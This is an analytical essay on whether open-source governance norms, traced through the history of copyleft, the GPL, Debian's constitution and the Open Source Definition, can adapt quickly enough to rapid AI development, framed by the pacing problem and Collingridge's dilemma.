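# Whether Open-Source Governance Norms Can Adapt to Rapid AI Development

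## What open-source governance is, and the argument that it is too slow for AI

Open-source governance is the set of rules and habits that people who write software together use to decide how to license it, who may change the shared code, when to release it and how to settle disputes. It applies to free and open-source software (FOSS), which anyone may use, study, change and share. Examples include the Linux kernel, the Python programming language and Debian, an operating system that volunteers build on top of Linux.

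Governance is much more ordinary than the bylaws and person in charge that outsiders tend to picture, as the developer and organiser Shauna Gordon-McKeon argued in *From Commit Bits to Bylaws*, a 2023 conference session. In *The emergence of governance norms in volunteer-driven open source communities*, the researcher Mirko Boehm includes in governance every written or unwritten norm that regulates how contributors and their community deal with each other. An open-source governance norm, then, is a written or unwritten rule or shared expectation about how people license, build, release and make decisions about open-source software.

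### Licences and copyleft

Copyright law gives the author of a program control over copying and changing it. Anyone else needs permission, which a software licence grants in writing, with whatever conditions the owner attaches. Software is therefore closed by default. The lawyers' group Blue Oak Council explains in its *Open Software Licensing Primer* that owners open it by replacing that default with written terms that let strangers use and pass on the code at little risk.

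Some open licences, such as BSD, let a company improve the code and sell the result without publishing the improvements. Copyleft prevents this. *What is Copyleft?*, from the GNU Project, describes the method in two steps. Developers first assert copyright over the program, then add distribution terms that let everyone use, change and redistribute it, provided that whoever redistributes it passes on the same terms. If the developers gave up their copyright instead, a middleman could make a few changes and sell the result as a closed product, leaving the next user with none of the original freedom.

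The condition applies when someone distributes the program, so a firm that alters it only for internal use owes nobody the source code. A stricter variant, the Affero licence, also covers programs that the public uses over a network. The GNU Project describes a programmer whose employer wants to keep her improvements proprietary. Once the employer learns that it can lawfully distribute them only as free software, it usually releases them rather than throw them away. Authors enforce the condition through copyright, so an author who abandoned the copyright could not enforce it.

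The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, judges licences against the ten criteria of its Open Source Definition, which it adapted in 1998 from a set of Debian guidelines. Some licences described as open do not meet these criteria. *How Licenses Learn* (Choksi and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a licence as "a statement of values, in legally executable form". It compares a licence to a zoning code, which lets people build what they like, or nothing, but sets out how neighbours must accommodate one another.

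### Who holds authority in a project

An outsider who wants to fix something in an open-source project edits a copy of the code and submits the change as a proposal, called a pull request. A maintainer, who has authority over changes to the project, reads the proposal and either merges it or rejects it. In a small project the maintainer is often the founder, whom developers half-jokingly call the "benevolent dictator for life".

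Larger projects also need a way to settle disagreements. In *How do open source projects make decisions*, Robertson (2026) compared sixteen projects and bodies and found three methods: a vote against a written threshold, a search for consensus in which people can object, and a final say for one person, company or small group. Most projects combine two of these. Whether a foundation or a company backs a project predicts little about who makes its decisions.

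Python's founder, Guido van Rossum, had the final say on the project until he stepped down in July 2018. The core developers then voted on competing governance proposals, and by December they had the beginnings of a new constitution, *PEP 13* (2018). Under it, they elect a five-member steering council, and no more than two members may work for the same employer. This was a smaller change than it seems, because according to Robertson, van Rossum or his delegate had sided with the community on 99 percent of the proposals on which the community had a view.

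Debian spreads authority more widely. Under the constitution that Debian (1998) adopted and last amended in 2022, individual developers decide about their own work, and nobody can order a volunteer to do anything. A technical committee settles technical disputes. The developers elect a leader every year and can override the leader by general resolution, a binding vote of all developers.

A foundation is a nonprofit that holds what a loose group of people cannot easily hold, such as money, trademarks and contracts. It does not necessarily govern the projects it supports. Software in the Public Interest, for example, holds funds for Debian but has no authority over Debian's decisions. Other foundations do more, such as the Linux Foundation, which hosts whole projects.

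All these arrangements rest on the right to fork, that is, to continue a project independently from a copy of its code. (Developers also use the word for the working copy behind an ordinary pull request, which is harmless, as Karl Fogel notes in the section *Forks* of his handbook *Producing Open Source Software*.) In the chapter *Social and Political Infrastructure*, Fogel argues that the possibility of a fork matters more than actual forks, which are rare, because a leader whose followers could all leave with a copy of the project has a strong reason to compromise first.

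On 20 March 2024, the company behind Redis, a widely used database, replaced its BSD licence with two licences that were more restrictive. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation (2024) announced Valkey, a fork that would continue from Redis 7.2.4 under the BSD licence. Arch Linux then told users of its operating system, in *Valkey to replace Redis*, that it would support the Redis package for about another fourteen days.

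### Norms, laws, licence terms and technical controls

Four things can steer what people do with open-source code, and they change at different speeds. A law binds everyone in a country whether or not they agree to it; copyright law matters most here. A licence term, such as the copyleft condition, binds those who use the code under that licence, and the owner can sue over a breach. A technical control makes some conduct impossible or harder. For example, in 2026 GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, began letting maintainers reserve pull requests for approved collaborators (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*).

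A norm works through what people expect of each other. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, reports that in August 2026 Debian's developers rejected a ban on the use of large language models, the AI systems that generate text and code. They chose to encourage contributors to disclose such use, but not to require it. A contributor who doesn't disclose it breaks no law or licence term, and no server rejects the upload, so the only consequence, if any, is that other developers may think less of them.

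In practice, the four depend on one another. For example, many programmers share the norm that whoever benefits from shared code should share in return. Copyleft turns that norm into a licence condition, and copyright law makes the condition enforceable. But changing a law requires a legislature and changing a licence requires the copyright owners' consent, while a platform's engineers can add a control in a single release. A norm changes only when enough people change their minds, and the timing of that can't be planned.

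### Where AI meets these communities

Current AI models are programs whose behaviour depends on their parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set by training the model on data. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers so that anyone can download and run the model, whether or not the training data and code are public. Rules about source code fit weights poorly because a programmer can read source code to see what it does, but can learn almost nothing from reading a file of weights. Rebuilding the model also requires the training data and a great deal of computing power. People who download the model can still alter it by training it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

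The first of three ways AI reaches open-source communities is through the release of open-weight models. These releases immediately led to problems with terminology. Meta released Llama 2 as "open source" under a licence whose restrictions contradicted open-source principles, which All Things Open treats as the most prominent misuse of the term.

AI can also produce a plausible patch or bug report in seconds, but a maintainer still has to read it. Chiang describes projects restricting submissions from outsiders because so many are low-quality. For example, curl, a data transfer tool, stopped paying people for reporting vulnerabilities. Chiang doubts that such limits are enough, because the attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm published malicious releases from accounts that other developers already trusted.

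AI can also help attackers. They can read open-source code like anyone else, and a model that finds flaws for a maintainer also finds them for an intruder. Emily Dardaman argues more generally in *Designed for us* (2023) that a project may attract bad actors who are more eager to exploit it than volunteers are to improve it, and that AI makes both good and bad effects grow faster.

### Dardaman's claim

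In July 2023, Dardaman wrote a post on each of the four days of FOSSY, a conference on free and open-source software in Portland, Oregon. At the time, she was an ambassador of the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's think tank, studying how people and AI systems work together. On the second day, she attended Stefano Maffulli's workshop *Defining Open Source AI*, which the schedule lists for Friday 14 July. She identifies the conference as FOSSY 2023 in her fourth-day post, *Enabling collective intelligence*.

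In her second post, *Defining Open* (2023), Dardaman writes that free and open-source software (FOSS) refined its principles over twenty years during the early internet, evolving alongside regulation and technology. She argues that decentralised movements need time to adapt, but that this one needs "20 years' worth of evolution in just a few months" to cope with advanced AI. She asks whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to something like human flourishing. She also asks whether the community should revisit its rule against discriminating between fields of use, given that a model has generated candidate chemical weapons. She says that nobody knows the answer to either question and that people need to find out quickly.

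She states a need and leaves a question open, but she doesn't argue that the communities will fail. The workshop she describes was itself an attempt to adapt. Maffulli, who then ran the OSI, was asking participants what shared principles could do for AI what the Open Source Definition had done for software. Taken literally, her few months ended long ago. More than three years have passed since, long enough to leave a record that people can check.

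### The pessimistic argument

Readers who find the remark alarming probably have a longer argument in mind, reconstructed below. Dardaman supplies material for the first four steps and part of the fifth, but she does not link the steps into this argument or draw its conclusion.

1. The norms of open source took decades to form.
2. They needed that long, because they formed through repeated contact with law and technology.
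3. Advanced AI changes within months.
4. It brings risks that the norms either leave open or forbid communities to address.
5. Communities without a central authority cannot speed up enough to match it.

Therefore open-source communities will not respond to advanced AI in time.

Whether open-source norms took decades to develop depends on what we measure. The Open Source Initiative (2006) reports that its definition has been stable since 1998, apart from minor rewording and one clause added in 2004, so the text took far less than twenty years to write. If refining the norms took two decades, it happened as people applied the text to individual licences and disputes. The useful measure is therefore the time between a problem first appearing and projects following a rule to address it.

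The second premise is stronger and harder to test, because a process that took a long time might have been able to go faster. Choksi and Grimmelmann's account of licence drafting supports it. They describe the process as slow and iterative, and think the arguing matters because it is how a community finds out what it values. But they also draw on the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman's study of Debian, in which change comes partly through "punctuated crises". In 2005, with a release and a leadership election both close, Debian's release manager announced a plan to support fewer types of computer, and a furious argument followed about who had the right to decide this. If norms change in bursts when a crisis forces a decision, their average pace over twenty years is a poor guide to how fast they can change. A norm that a community wrote before any trouble arose, and that then held up, would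 count against the premise.

Release dates and test scores are easy ways to measure the pace of AI, but they are not very relevant to whether open-source governance can keep up. A new model makes a norm obsolete only if it creates a problem the norm cannot handle. A rule that holds human contributors responsible for everything they submit could last through many generations of models, but a single new model might defeat a rule that relies on reviewers spotting machine-written code. A list of norms that worked until an advance in AI broke them would support the argument that open-source governance is too slow.

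The premise about risks joins two claims that need different evidence. Where the norms leave something open, as All Things Open says traditional licences and definitions do for datasets and models, a community can write a new rule without giving up an old one. It has to give up an old rule only where the norms forbid what it wants to do. For example, a licence that bars weapons research is not an open-source licence under the OSI's definition, even if the restriction is sensible. The evidence needed in such cases is whether other means, such as a law, a platform's rules or a decision not to publish, can deal with the danger without changing the norm. If they can, the prohibition is less of a problem than the argument supposes.

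Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. Boehm opens with two cases that support the pessimist's view. In February 2016, members of KDE, a community that makes desktop software, announced that they were drafting a vision statement. Close to 350 messages followed, almost half of the community's discussion in the first half of that year, and some contributors left in anger. At the Free Software Foundation Europe, an advocacy group, a code of conduct was circulated in May 2016 and stalled after a few objections. It set off more than 200 emails in two weeks that October and passed in October 2017, 17 months after it was first circulated, without substantial changes.

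Boehm blames this on communities that put off writing down how they decide, which lets established members derail what they dislike, rather than on decentralisation itself. If he is right, communities with written procedures should do better, which can be tested. Debian's constitution allows two to three weeks for discussing a general resolution and two for voting, and the leader can shorten each by up to a week. Its *General Resolution* on language models (2026) was still under discussion in late July, and the result was out by the end of August. The procedure can therefore be quick, but it starts only when someone makes a proposal, and by then programmers had been using AI tools for years.

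Proposals can also fail without any dispute. Robertson recalls a WordPress working group that recommended in 2015 that a few related settings be grouped together. She has found no record that the recommendation reached anyone able to decide on it, and eleven years later one of the settings is still in the same row of the same page.

The Redis fork took eight days because the people who forked needed nobody's consent. Forking changes who runs a project but not what thousands of other projects accept as open source, and a shared definition loses much of its use if every group keeps its own. Evidence that one project can move quickly therefore applies only partly to norms that projects share. AI may also speed up the communities themselves. Dardaman enjoyed a talk at FOSSY by Justin Dorfman about whether AI models could take some of the load off maintainers who are short of time and burning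 out. Maintainers could measure whether these models save them more hours than they spend dealing with AI-written submissions.

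## How the norms formed alongside law and technology

The pessimistic argument starts with two historical claims, that open-source norms took decades to form and that they needed that long. Dated episodes can test both claims. The useful dates for each norm are when the problem appeared, when someone finished a text that answered it, and when other people followed the text or a court upheld it. Getting people to accept a norm usually took longer than writing it down.

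### From the Emacs commune to the GPL

Copyleft grew out of the informal rules for sharing a text editor. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was the main creator of Emacs in the 1970s. By 1981 he was giving it away on condition that users send every improvement back to him, an arrangement he called a commune. Kelty (2008) points out in *Two Bits* that the rules were hardly binding in law. People followed them because of Stallman's reputation, his hectoring or their own wish to reciprocate.

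The US Congress overhauled copyright law in 1976 and extended it explicitly to software in 1980, while much of the industry still protected code as a trade secret. Kelty found ample evidence in old mailing lists that programmers understood the changes poorly and that practices changed more slowly than the law.

On 12 April 1983, James Gosling announced that the company Unipress would sell his version of Emacs for the Unix operating system, which he had distributed free of charge for years. At least one user who had sent him code felt betrayed. Stallman called the sale "software sabotage", and on 27 September he announced that he would write a complete free replacement for Unix, called GNU. In *Initial Announcement*, Stallman (1983) writes that he cannot in good conscience sign a software licence agreement, but he offers no licence of his own. In a later note, he admits that he had not yet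 clearly separated freedom from price.

Stallman's first copyleft licence came out with GNU Emacs in 1985, about two years after Gosling's announcement. In *GNU Emacs General Public License*, Stallman (1985) complains that most companies' licences leave users "at the mercy of those companies" and contrasts his own with them. That June, people noticed Gosling's copyright notice in some of Stallman's files. Stallman said that a friend had Gosling's permission, but neither the friend nor Gosling could produce a record of it. For weeks, programmers argued on mailing lists about what counted as infringement, which no court had settled. Stallman avoided the question by rewriting the disputed code. He decided to do this on 27 June, and by 5 July people were testing a version without that code.

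The general licence took much longer. Until 1989 each GNU program had its own licence, with only small differences between them. *Free as in Freedom* (Williams, 2002) quotes an email of November 1986 in which the programmer John Gilmore suggested replacing the word "EMACS" in the licence with "SOFTWARE". Stallman worked with a lawyer, Jerry Cohen, to combine the licences into the GNU General Public License (GPL). *Introduction to the Licenses* (Smith and Stallman, 2010) dates its release to 1 February 1989, which was 27 months after Gilmore's email and 70 months after Gosling's announcement.

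Part of this delay improved the licence. The commune's rules required users to share all their changes, whereas the GPL demands source code only from people who distribute a changed version. "It was wrong to require people to publish all changes," Williams quotes Stallman. A general licence written in 1983 would probably have contained the old demand. But Smith and Stallman say that the GPL of 1989 differed little in substance from the licences just before it, so Stallman can't have spent the last part of the delay rethinking the terms. He was writing a compiler and a debugger in those years, and the separate licences served GNU's own programs well enough.

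Before the GPL, outside developers who wanted copyleft had to adapt one of the GNU licences to their own programs, and many did not bother. The GPL gave them a ready-made text, and it spread. Rich Morin, who compiled tapes of free programs for a user group, noticed around 1989 that the best programs typically came under the GPL, and Smith and Stallman report that most free software projects adopted it during the 1990s. Cohen recalls that the early response was sceptical and at times hostile.

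Free software licences took longer to address software patents. The US patent office began granting these patents after the Supreme Court decided *Diamond v. Diehr* in 1981. A patent holder could allow one firm to distribute a free program and forbid everyone else, which would defeat copyleft even if nobody broke the licence. In 1991, Stallman added a clause to version 2 of the GPL requiring anyone bound by conflicting terms to stop distributing the program. This was ten years after the decision, although the GPL itself was only two years old.

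### A definition written in about a month

In 1997, Debian's developers were building an entirely free system, but programmers were describing several licences as free, and people kept asking on the mailing list which ones Debian could accept. Bruce Perens, who led the project, remembers another prompt. Ean Schuessler, a developer, had complained to an employee of Red Hat, a company with its own version of Linux, that Red Hat had never spelled out its social contract with the free software community. Perens decided to write one for Debian.

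Perens posted a two-part draft in June 1997. Debian's developers refined it by email for most of the month and then voted to approve it, as he told the project's announcement list. Debian (1997) dates the ratification to 5 July. The first part, the Debian Social Contract, set out the project's promises, such as keeping its bug reports public. The second part, the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), set out what a licence must allow before Debian treats a program as free. Recipients must be able to sell or give away copies, change the program and obtain its source code, and the licence may not discriminate between people or purposes. One guideline lets a program's author require others to distribute changes to the source separately from the original, and the developers labelled it a compromise in the text.

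Perens could write quickly because other people had already worked out the licences. He says he did not have Stallman's published list of freedoms to hand and drew mainly on the licences Debian was already using. The last guideline names three of them as examples: the GPL, the BSD licence and the Artistic License. By then, programmers had been using copyleft licences for twelve years.

On 16 July, eleven days after ratification, Perens answered a developer who had noticed that the Social Contract used "non-free" in two senses. In Debian's *Non-free, Contrib and CDs* (1997), he explains that the "non-free" directory held only the non-free programs that Debian had the right to distribute. On 15 November, Perens complained in *Linux Distributions and The Free Software Community* (1997) that no other Linux distribution had published a statement like the Social Contract.

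On 22 January 1998, Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its web browser. Perens (1999) writes in *The Open Source Definition* that Eric Raymond, who was advising Netscape, insisted that the browser's licence comply with the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), because otherwise nobody would take it seriously as free software. In early February (accounts differ on the date), participants at a meeting in Palo Alto chose "open source" as a label that would put off business people less than "free software" did. Perens suggested the DFSG as its definition, removed the references to Debian and announced the result as the Open Source Definition (OSD) on 9 February, 18 days after Netscape's announcement and seven months after Debian's vote.

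*History of the Open Source effort* (Raymond, 1998) records that 18 leading figures in the movement voted on 7 April to endorse the new term, "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had a formal list of approved licences by October 1999. Some programmers preferred the old name, and Stallman objected that the campaign neglected freedom. The OSI failed to get a trademark on "open source", so the definition works only as long as people agree to use the phrase that way.

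Debian would never have packaged a program without its source code, so its guidelines did not need to rule that out in detail. When the OSI quickly reused the text as a standard for everybody, some distributors thought they could leave out the source and still use the label, so the OSI had to tighten the wording.

### How Debian settled what its leader was for

Within months of the vote on his guidelines, Perens had lost the confidence of many Debian developers. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007), O'Mahony and Ferraro treat his departure as a turning point. They chose Debian because it was old enough to have faced problems of authority and had changed leaders often, with nine in 13 years. They held 48 interviews and analysed 17,317 mailing-list messages, 34 election platforms, four election debates, notes from 32 meetings and five general resolutions. Each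 coded the material independently, and an outside researcher who classified the platforms agreed with them 84 percent of the time.

They divide the history into four phases. In the first, from 1993 to 1997, Debian had no formal rules about authority. The founder listened to contributors but had the last word, and when he left he handed the project to Perens. Perens began calling himself president and started several projects to manage Debian's growth, but nobody had agreed to give him that much authority. He proposed an elected board, partly to escape the "often quite awkward" position of being the only person with real power. Some developers then persuaded him to withdraw from the election.

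From 1997 to 1999 the developers designed a replacement. The next leader, Ian Jackson, led the drafting of a constitution that created a formal but weak post of project leader. The leader must act in line with the developers' consensus and has no more say over the code than anyone else. The developers can overrule or remove the leader.

The study's dates for this phase conflict with Debian's records. O'Mahony and Ferraro write that 357 developers ratified the constitution and that the first election under it took place in January 1998. But Debian (1998) counted 86 valid votes (357 may be the number of developers entitled to vote), and Debian's version history dates ratification to 2 December 1998, eleven months after the supposed election. *Debian Elects A New Leader* (Webster, 1999) describes an election that does fit the records, in which Wichert Akkerman beat three rivals. He took over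 from Jackson in February 1999. Discussion of the constitution had begun in early 1998, so it took most of a year to write and adopt.

Between 1999 and 2003, the developers tried out different ideas of what the leader should do. Candidates who promised a hands-off approach never won, which is odd given how carefully the constitution limited the post, and neither did candidates who wanted to manage the technical work. The winners offered either a vision for the project or plans to improve its organisation. From 2003 to 2006, every winner was what the researchers call an organisation leader, someone who wanted to motivate volunteers and rally them around shared goals, and who accepted that a leader could not give orders. Organisational matters took up 37 percent of the average candidate's platform in 1999 and 73 percent in 2006. In 2006, some developers tried to remove the leader through the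 constitutional procedure and lost.

Candidates' platforms show only what they thought voters wanted to hear, so O'Mahony and Ferraro also tested what distinguished the developers who held senior posts in 2003. These posts were the project leader, the secretary, the release coordinators, the manager of developer accounts and the members of the technical committee. They had complete data on 815 of the 831 developers and used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. They measured technical contribution by the number of packages a developer maintained and the number of people who used them. They measured organisational work by the number of messages a developer sent to the main mailing list and the number of other developers they had met. They could count meetings because Debian developers check each other's identity documents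 in person and then sign each other's cryptographic keys, which leaves a dated record.

Developers whose packages had more users were more likely to hold a senior post, but those who maintained more packages were less likely to. Messages made no significant difference once the model included meetings. Each additional developer met in person raised the odds of holding a senior post by about 6 percent. The researchers estimated that ten more meetings raised the odds by 56 percent, although compounding the 6 percent figure gives over 70 percent. Members of the leadership team had met 43 other developers on average, compared with fewer than ten for all developers.

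The sample is less informative than its size suggests. The published averages imply that the team had about eight members, so the model estimates seven effects from about eight leaders. The researchers reran it with a method designed for rare outcomes and got similar results, but that can't make up for so few leaders. Most of the posts were filled by appointment, so the test is weak evidence of what voters valued. People who met many colleagues may have earned trust, built coalitions or seemed likely to return favours, and O'Mahony and Ferraro say that their data cannot separate these explanations. They also present Debian as a single case, which shows only that a community can develop a government in this way.

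The phases are better evidence about speed than the regression is. Debian had a constitution within a year of starting to discuss one, then took more than four years to agree on its leader's role. In the meantime, yearly elections let the developers change their minds without amending the text. Sadowski, Sadowski-Rasters and Duysters (2007), in *Transition of Governance in a Mature Open Software Source Community*, instead explain Debian's new controls as a response to the opportunities that source packages created and to differences in how groups within the project learned. On that account, technology contributed to the constitution, as did a quarrel over one leader.

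### Lawsuits, servers and locked devices

In March 2003 the SCO Group, a software company that claimed to own the rights to Unix, sued IBM for allegedly putting Unix code into Linux. Linux developers rebutted many of SCO's claims, but they sometimes had to search mailing lists from the early 1990s to find where a piece of code came from. In May 2004 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and had the final say over its kernel, introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change to certify that they wrote it or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence.

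The kernel developers began signing off their changes 14 months after the lawsuit was filed, but the courts took much longer to settle the dispute. A jury found in 2010 that another company, Novell, owned the disputed copyrights, and the case against IBM ended only in 2021.

The GPL had meanwhile developed two gaps. Web companies could run modified GPL programs on their own servers without distributing them, so copyleft did not apply. TiVo, which made video recorders, published the source of its version of Linux but built machines that would not run a modified version. Stallman and others at the Free Software Foundation, the nonprofit he had founded, began discussing an update around 2002, as Smith and Stallman recall. They published a first draft in January 2006. Committees of advisers sorted the public comments and reported the arguments to Stallman, who made the decisions. The foundation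 published the finished GPL version 3 on 29 June 2007.

Under version 3, a company that sells consumer devices containing GPL software must generally give buyers what they need to install a modified version of that software. For software run on servers, a small company called Affero had already published a modified GPL in 2002, and the foundation issued its own version, the GNU AGPL, in November 2007. The process took about five years, and not everyone accepted the result. Torvalds disliked the rule on devices, and the Linux kernel, which TiVo had locked down, stayed on version 2.

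An American appeals court first backed open-source licences in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that released model-railway software under the Artistic License. He sued Matthew Katzer, whose company had used some of the files without the credits and notices the licence required. In 2007 a district court treated this as at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction. That would have left developers like Jacobsen with little remedy, because contract damages for software given away for free may be close to zero. On 13 August 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that the terms were conditions on the permission to copy, so a person who ignored them could be infringing copyright. The Open Source Initiative had helped to file a brief supporting open-source licensing.

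A Munich court upheld the GPL in 2004. The American ruling came later, 23 years after the first GNU Emacs licence and eleven years after Debian named the Artistic License as an example of a free licence. Businesses had begun to adopt open-source software before the ruling. According to Raymond, IBM announced in June 1998 that it would sell and support Apache, an open-source web server.

The company MongoDB had released its database under the Affero licence, which let cloud companies sell the database as a service as long as they shared their changes to it. On 16 October 2018, MongoDB switched to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), and asked the OSI to approve it. The SSPL required anyone who offered the program as a service to also publish the software around it, such as their tools for backup and monitoring. Reviewers objected that this requirement reached far beyond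 the licensed program and singled out one kind of business. MongoDB withdrew the application in March 2019 because it saw no prospect of consensus.

This happened quickly partly because the OSI's board never had to vote and nobody had to agree on new wording. But MongoDB kept the SSPL, and Redis adopted it as one of two licences in 2024. The definition survived, but the companies' complaint about cloud providers remained unanswered.

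### Whether the slowness was necessary

| Problem | Response, and who decided | Time to a finished text or decision | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of Gosling's Emacs, April 1983 | GPL version 1: Stallman, with a lawyer | 70 months (about 2 years to the first Emacs licence) | Most free software projects during the 1990s |
| Doubt about which licences Debian could accept, 1997 | DFSG: Debian's developers, by vote | About 1 month from the first draft | No other Linux distribution had followed by November 1997 |
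| Netscape's plan to release its code, January 1998 | OSD: Perens and Raymond | 18 days | 18 leading figures endorsed the term "open source" in April 1998 |
| Dispute over the Debian leader's authority, 1997 | Constitution: Debian's developers, by vote | Most of a year from the first discussion | Shared view of the leader's role from 2003 |
| SCO's lawsuit, March 2003 | Developer Certificate of Origin: Torvalds | 14 months | Linux kernel from 2004 |
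| Network services and locked devices, discussed from about 2002 | GPL version 3 and GNU AGPL: Stallman, after consultation | About 5 years | Partial, since the Linux kernel stayed on version 2 |
| Sale of databases as cloud services, 2018 | No change: the SSPL found too little support | Under 5 months | MongoDB kept the licence, and Redis later adopted it |

Most of the norms' texts did not take decades to write, though legal backing came closer to taking that long, at least in the United States. Acceptance fell in between, and its speed depended heavily on how many people had to agree. Torvalds could require a sign-off from everyone who wanted a change in the kernel, whereas Stallman could only publish version 3 of the GPL and hope that projects would adopt it.

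The second premise has better support. Contact with law or technology shaped almost every norm here, and Kelty argues that Stallman worked out the GPL during the Emacs dispute rather than from a principle he already held. These communities needed a legal problem to respond to, but they seldom waited for the law to settle. Stallman rewrote his code while the meaning of infringement was still unsettled, and the kernel developers signed off their changes while SCO was still in court.

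Much of the remaining delay seems to have come from a lack of urgency. When Stallman feared that people would stop using GNU Emacs, he replaced the disputed code in eight days. When Netscape's announcement gave Perens and Raymond an audience, they published a definition in less than three weeks. The longest waits came before anyone had published a draft. The first public draft of GPL version 3 appeared about four years after discussions began, and the final text followed 17 months later.

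These episodes are weak evidence that all these communities could have gone faster, because most of them are successes, which is why people remember them. A norm that someone rushed out and everyone ignored would leave little trace. The 17 months of public consultation on version 3 did not win over the kernel developers, and a shorter consultation would probably not have done better. Stallman also needed experience of the commune to see that he was asking too much of its members.

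People gained that experience by using the rules and running into problems, which need not take years if problems arise often. These episodes don't show how quickly a community can learn when new cases arrive every week, but they do suggest that it needs experience to draw on before it can write rules quickly. In June 1997, Perens could draw on a dozen years of copyleft licences. By contrast, Maffulli asked people in Portland to define open-source AI on 14 July 2023, four days before Meta released Llama 2.

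## What it means to adapt in time

Whether Maffulli's workshop came too late depends on how long the community then needed to produce a working rule and how long such a rule could still help.

The adaptation lag is the time from the appearance of a new problem to a working norm that deals with it. People have to recognise the problem, decide on a response, spread that decision to the projects and contributors it concerns, and make it effective, so that conduct changes enough to reduce the harm. The lag is the sum of these intervals:

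lag = recognition + decision + spread + effect

A community adapts in time if the lag before it responds is shorter than the period in which a response can still prevent the harm. Both periods start on the day the problem appears.

Scholars of regulation divide the process similarly. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on why law and ethics fall behind new technology. In one, David Rejeski complains of an "interminably long" sequence of identifying an issue, analysing it, making recommendations and implementing them. He has no separate stage for spreading a decision, probably because a regulation binds everyone it covers once it takes effect. An open-source community has to persuade people to adopt a decision, and it may fail, as Stallman did when he tried to persuade the kernel developers to adopt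 version 3 of the GPL.

The intervals can overlap, so the total lag is shorter than their sum if some projects copy a draft before its authors finish it. A late rule can still help when the harm is ongoing. If a maintainer loses ten hours a week to bad submissions, the rule can't recover the hours already lost, but it still saves the following week's. A rule against publishing a dangerous file is useless once someone has published it and nobody can recall it.

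### Adapting, restating and abandoning a norm

Adapting a norm means changing what it requires of people, or which cases it covers, so that it keeps serving its purpose. Stallman did this when he stopped requiring users to publish every change and asked only distributors for source code. A community restates a norm when it writes a new text that requires the same conduct. It abandons a norm when it gives up the norm's purpose, as a copyleft project would if it let companies close its code. A community can abandon a norm very quickly, so speed alone does not show that it has adapted successfully.

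One way to tell whether a norm has adapted or only been restated is to check whether it now discourages something it used to allow, or allows something it used to discourage. Debian's August 2026 vote barely meets this test, because it banned nothing but added an expectation that contributors disclose their use of language models.

Many new codes of conduct would fail this test. In the collection that Marchant and colleagues edited, Brian Rappert describes British efforts to draft codes that would keep biological research from being turned into weapons. He finds that such codes have mostly written down existing practice, but he thinks the drafting was worthwhile because it raised awareness and clarified responsibilities. If so, restating a norm may shorten the recognition interval when the next problem arrives. Restating it may even be enough if the old norm already covers the new case and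 people only need to hear that it does.

### The pacing problem

Lawyers call law's tendency to lag behind technology the "pacing problem". Andrew Askland, who introduces the 2011 collection, gives the example of privacy, where regulators write rules for a version of a technology that is already out of date. Marchant adds in his chapter that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades, while technology has accelerated. He describes a US statute in which Congress tied deadlines for cleaning up the air to a fixed ozone standard. In the same statute, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating that standard, so it could have foreseen the mismatch.

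Much of this explanation does not apply to voluntary norms. A US agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and then defend the result in court, whereas a maintainer can rewrite a project's contribution rules in an afternoon. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant similarly considers soft law easier to try out and drop than legislation. He uses the term for guidelines, private standards and other measures that create expectations but that nobody can directly enforce in court.

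Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled a database of 634 soft-law programmes on AI. According to Tech Monitor, the programmes date from 2001 to 2019, and about 90 percent appeared from 2017 to 2019. Organisations can therefore issue voluntary norms quickly once a subject attracts attention. But about two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept. In these cases, the pacing problem now lies in putting norms into effect rather than in adopting them.

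Marchant's example of a voluntary norm that works comes from stem cell research, where leading journals publish only researchers who follow the agreed standards. Open-source maintainers have similar power over people who want their code merged, but none over people who only download the code.

In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) also favour voluntary standards for AI, calling them the most promising "second-best" approach where ideal governance is out of reach. Both arguments compare voluntary norms with legislation, but voluntary norms could be faster than legislation and still too slow for AI.

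### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have predicted its effect on air quality. Today the effects are plain, but too much else depends on the car to change it easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then there are groups with an interest in keeping the technology.

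*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. But faster legislation would solve only the pacing problem, since even a legislature that could act overnight would not have known in 1908 what to forbid.

Collingridge thought that attempts at better prediction were doomed, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes are quick and inexpensive to discover and inexpensive to undo. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he offered several related strategies, such as keeping a range of technical options available so that nobody comes to rely on one.

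Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend without some idea of how severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such predictions. Croy proposes, more modestly, that developers who pursue several designs should include some that are easy to correct.

Open-source communities lack early knowledge as much as legislatures do, but the difficulty of late control varies more. If a project's new rule on submissions fails, its maintainers can withdraw it the following week. Forks also keep options open, because one can ban AI-written code while another accepts it, and developers can compare the results. A shared definition is harder to correct, because changing it would make the status of every project that chose its licence under the old text uncertain. Published model weights are even harder to control because nobody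 can recall them.

### How fast AI moves

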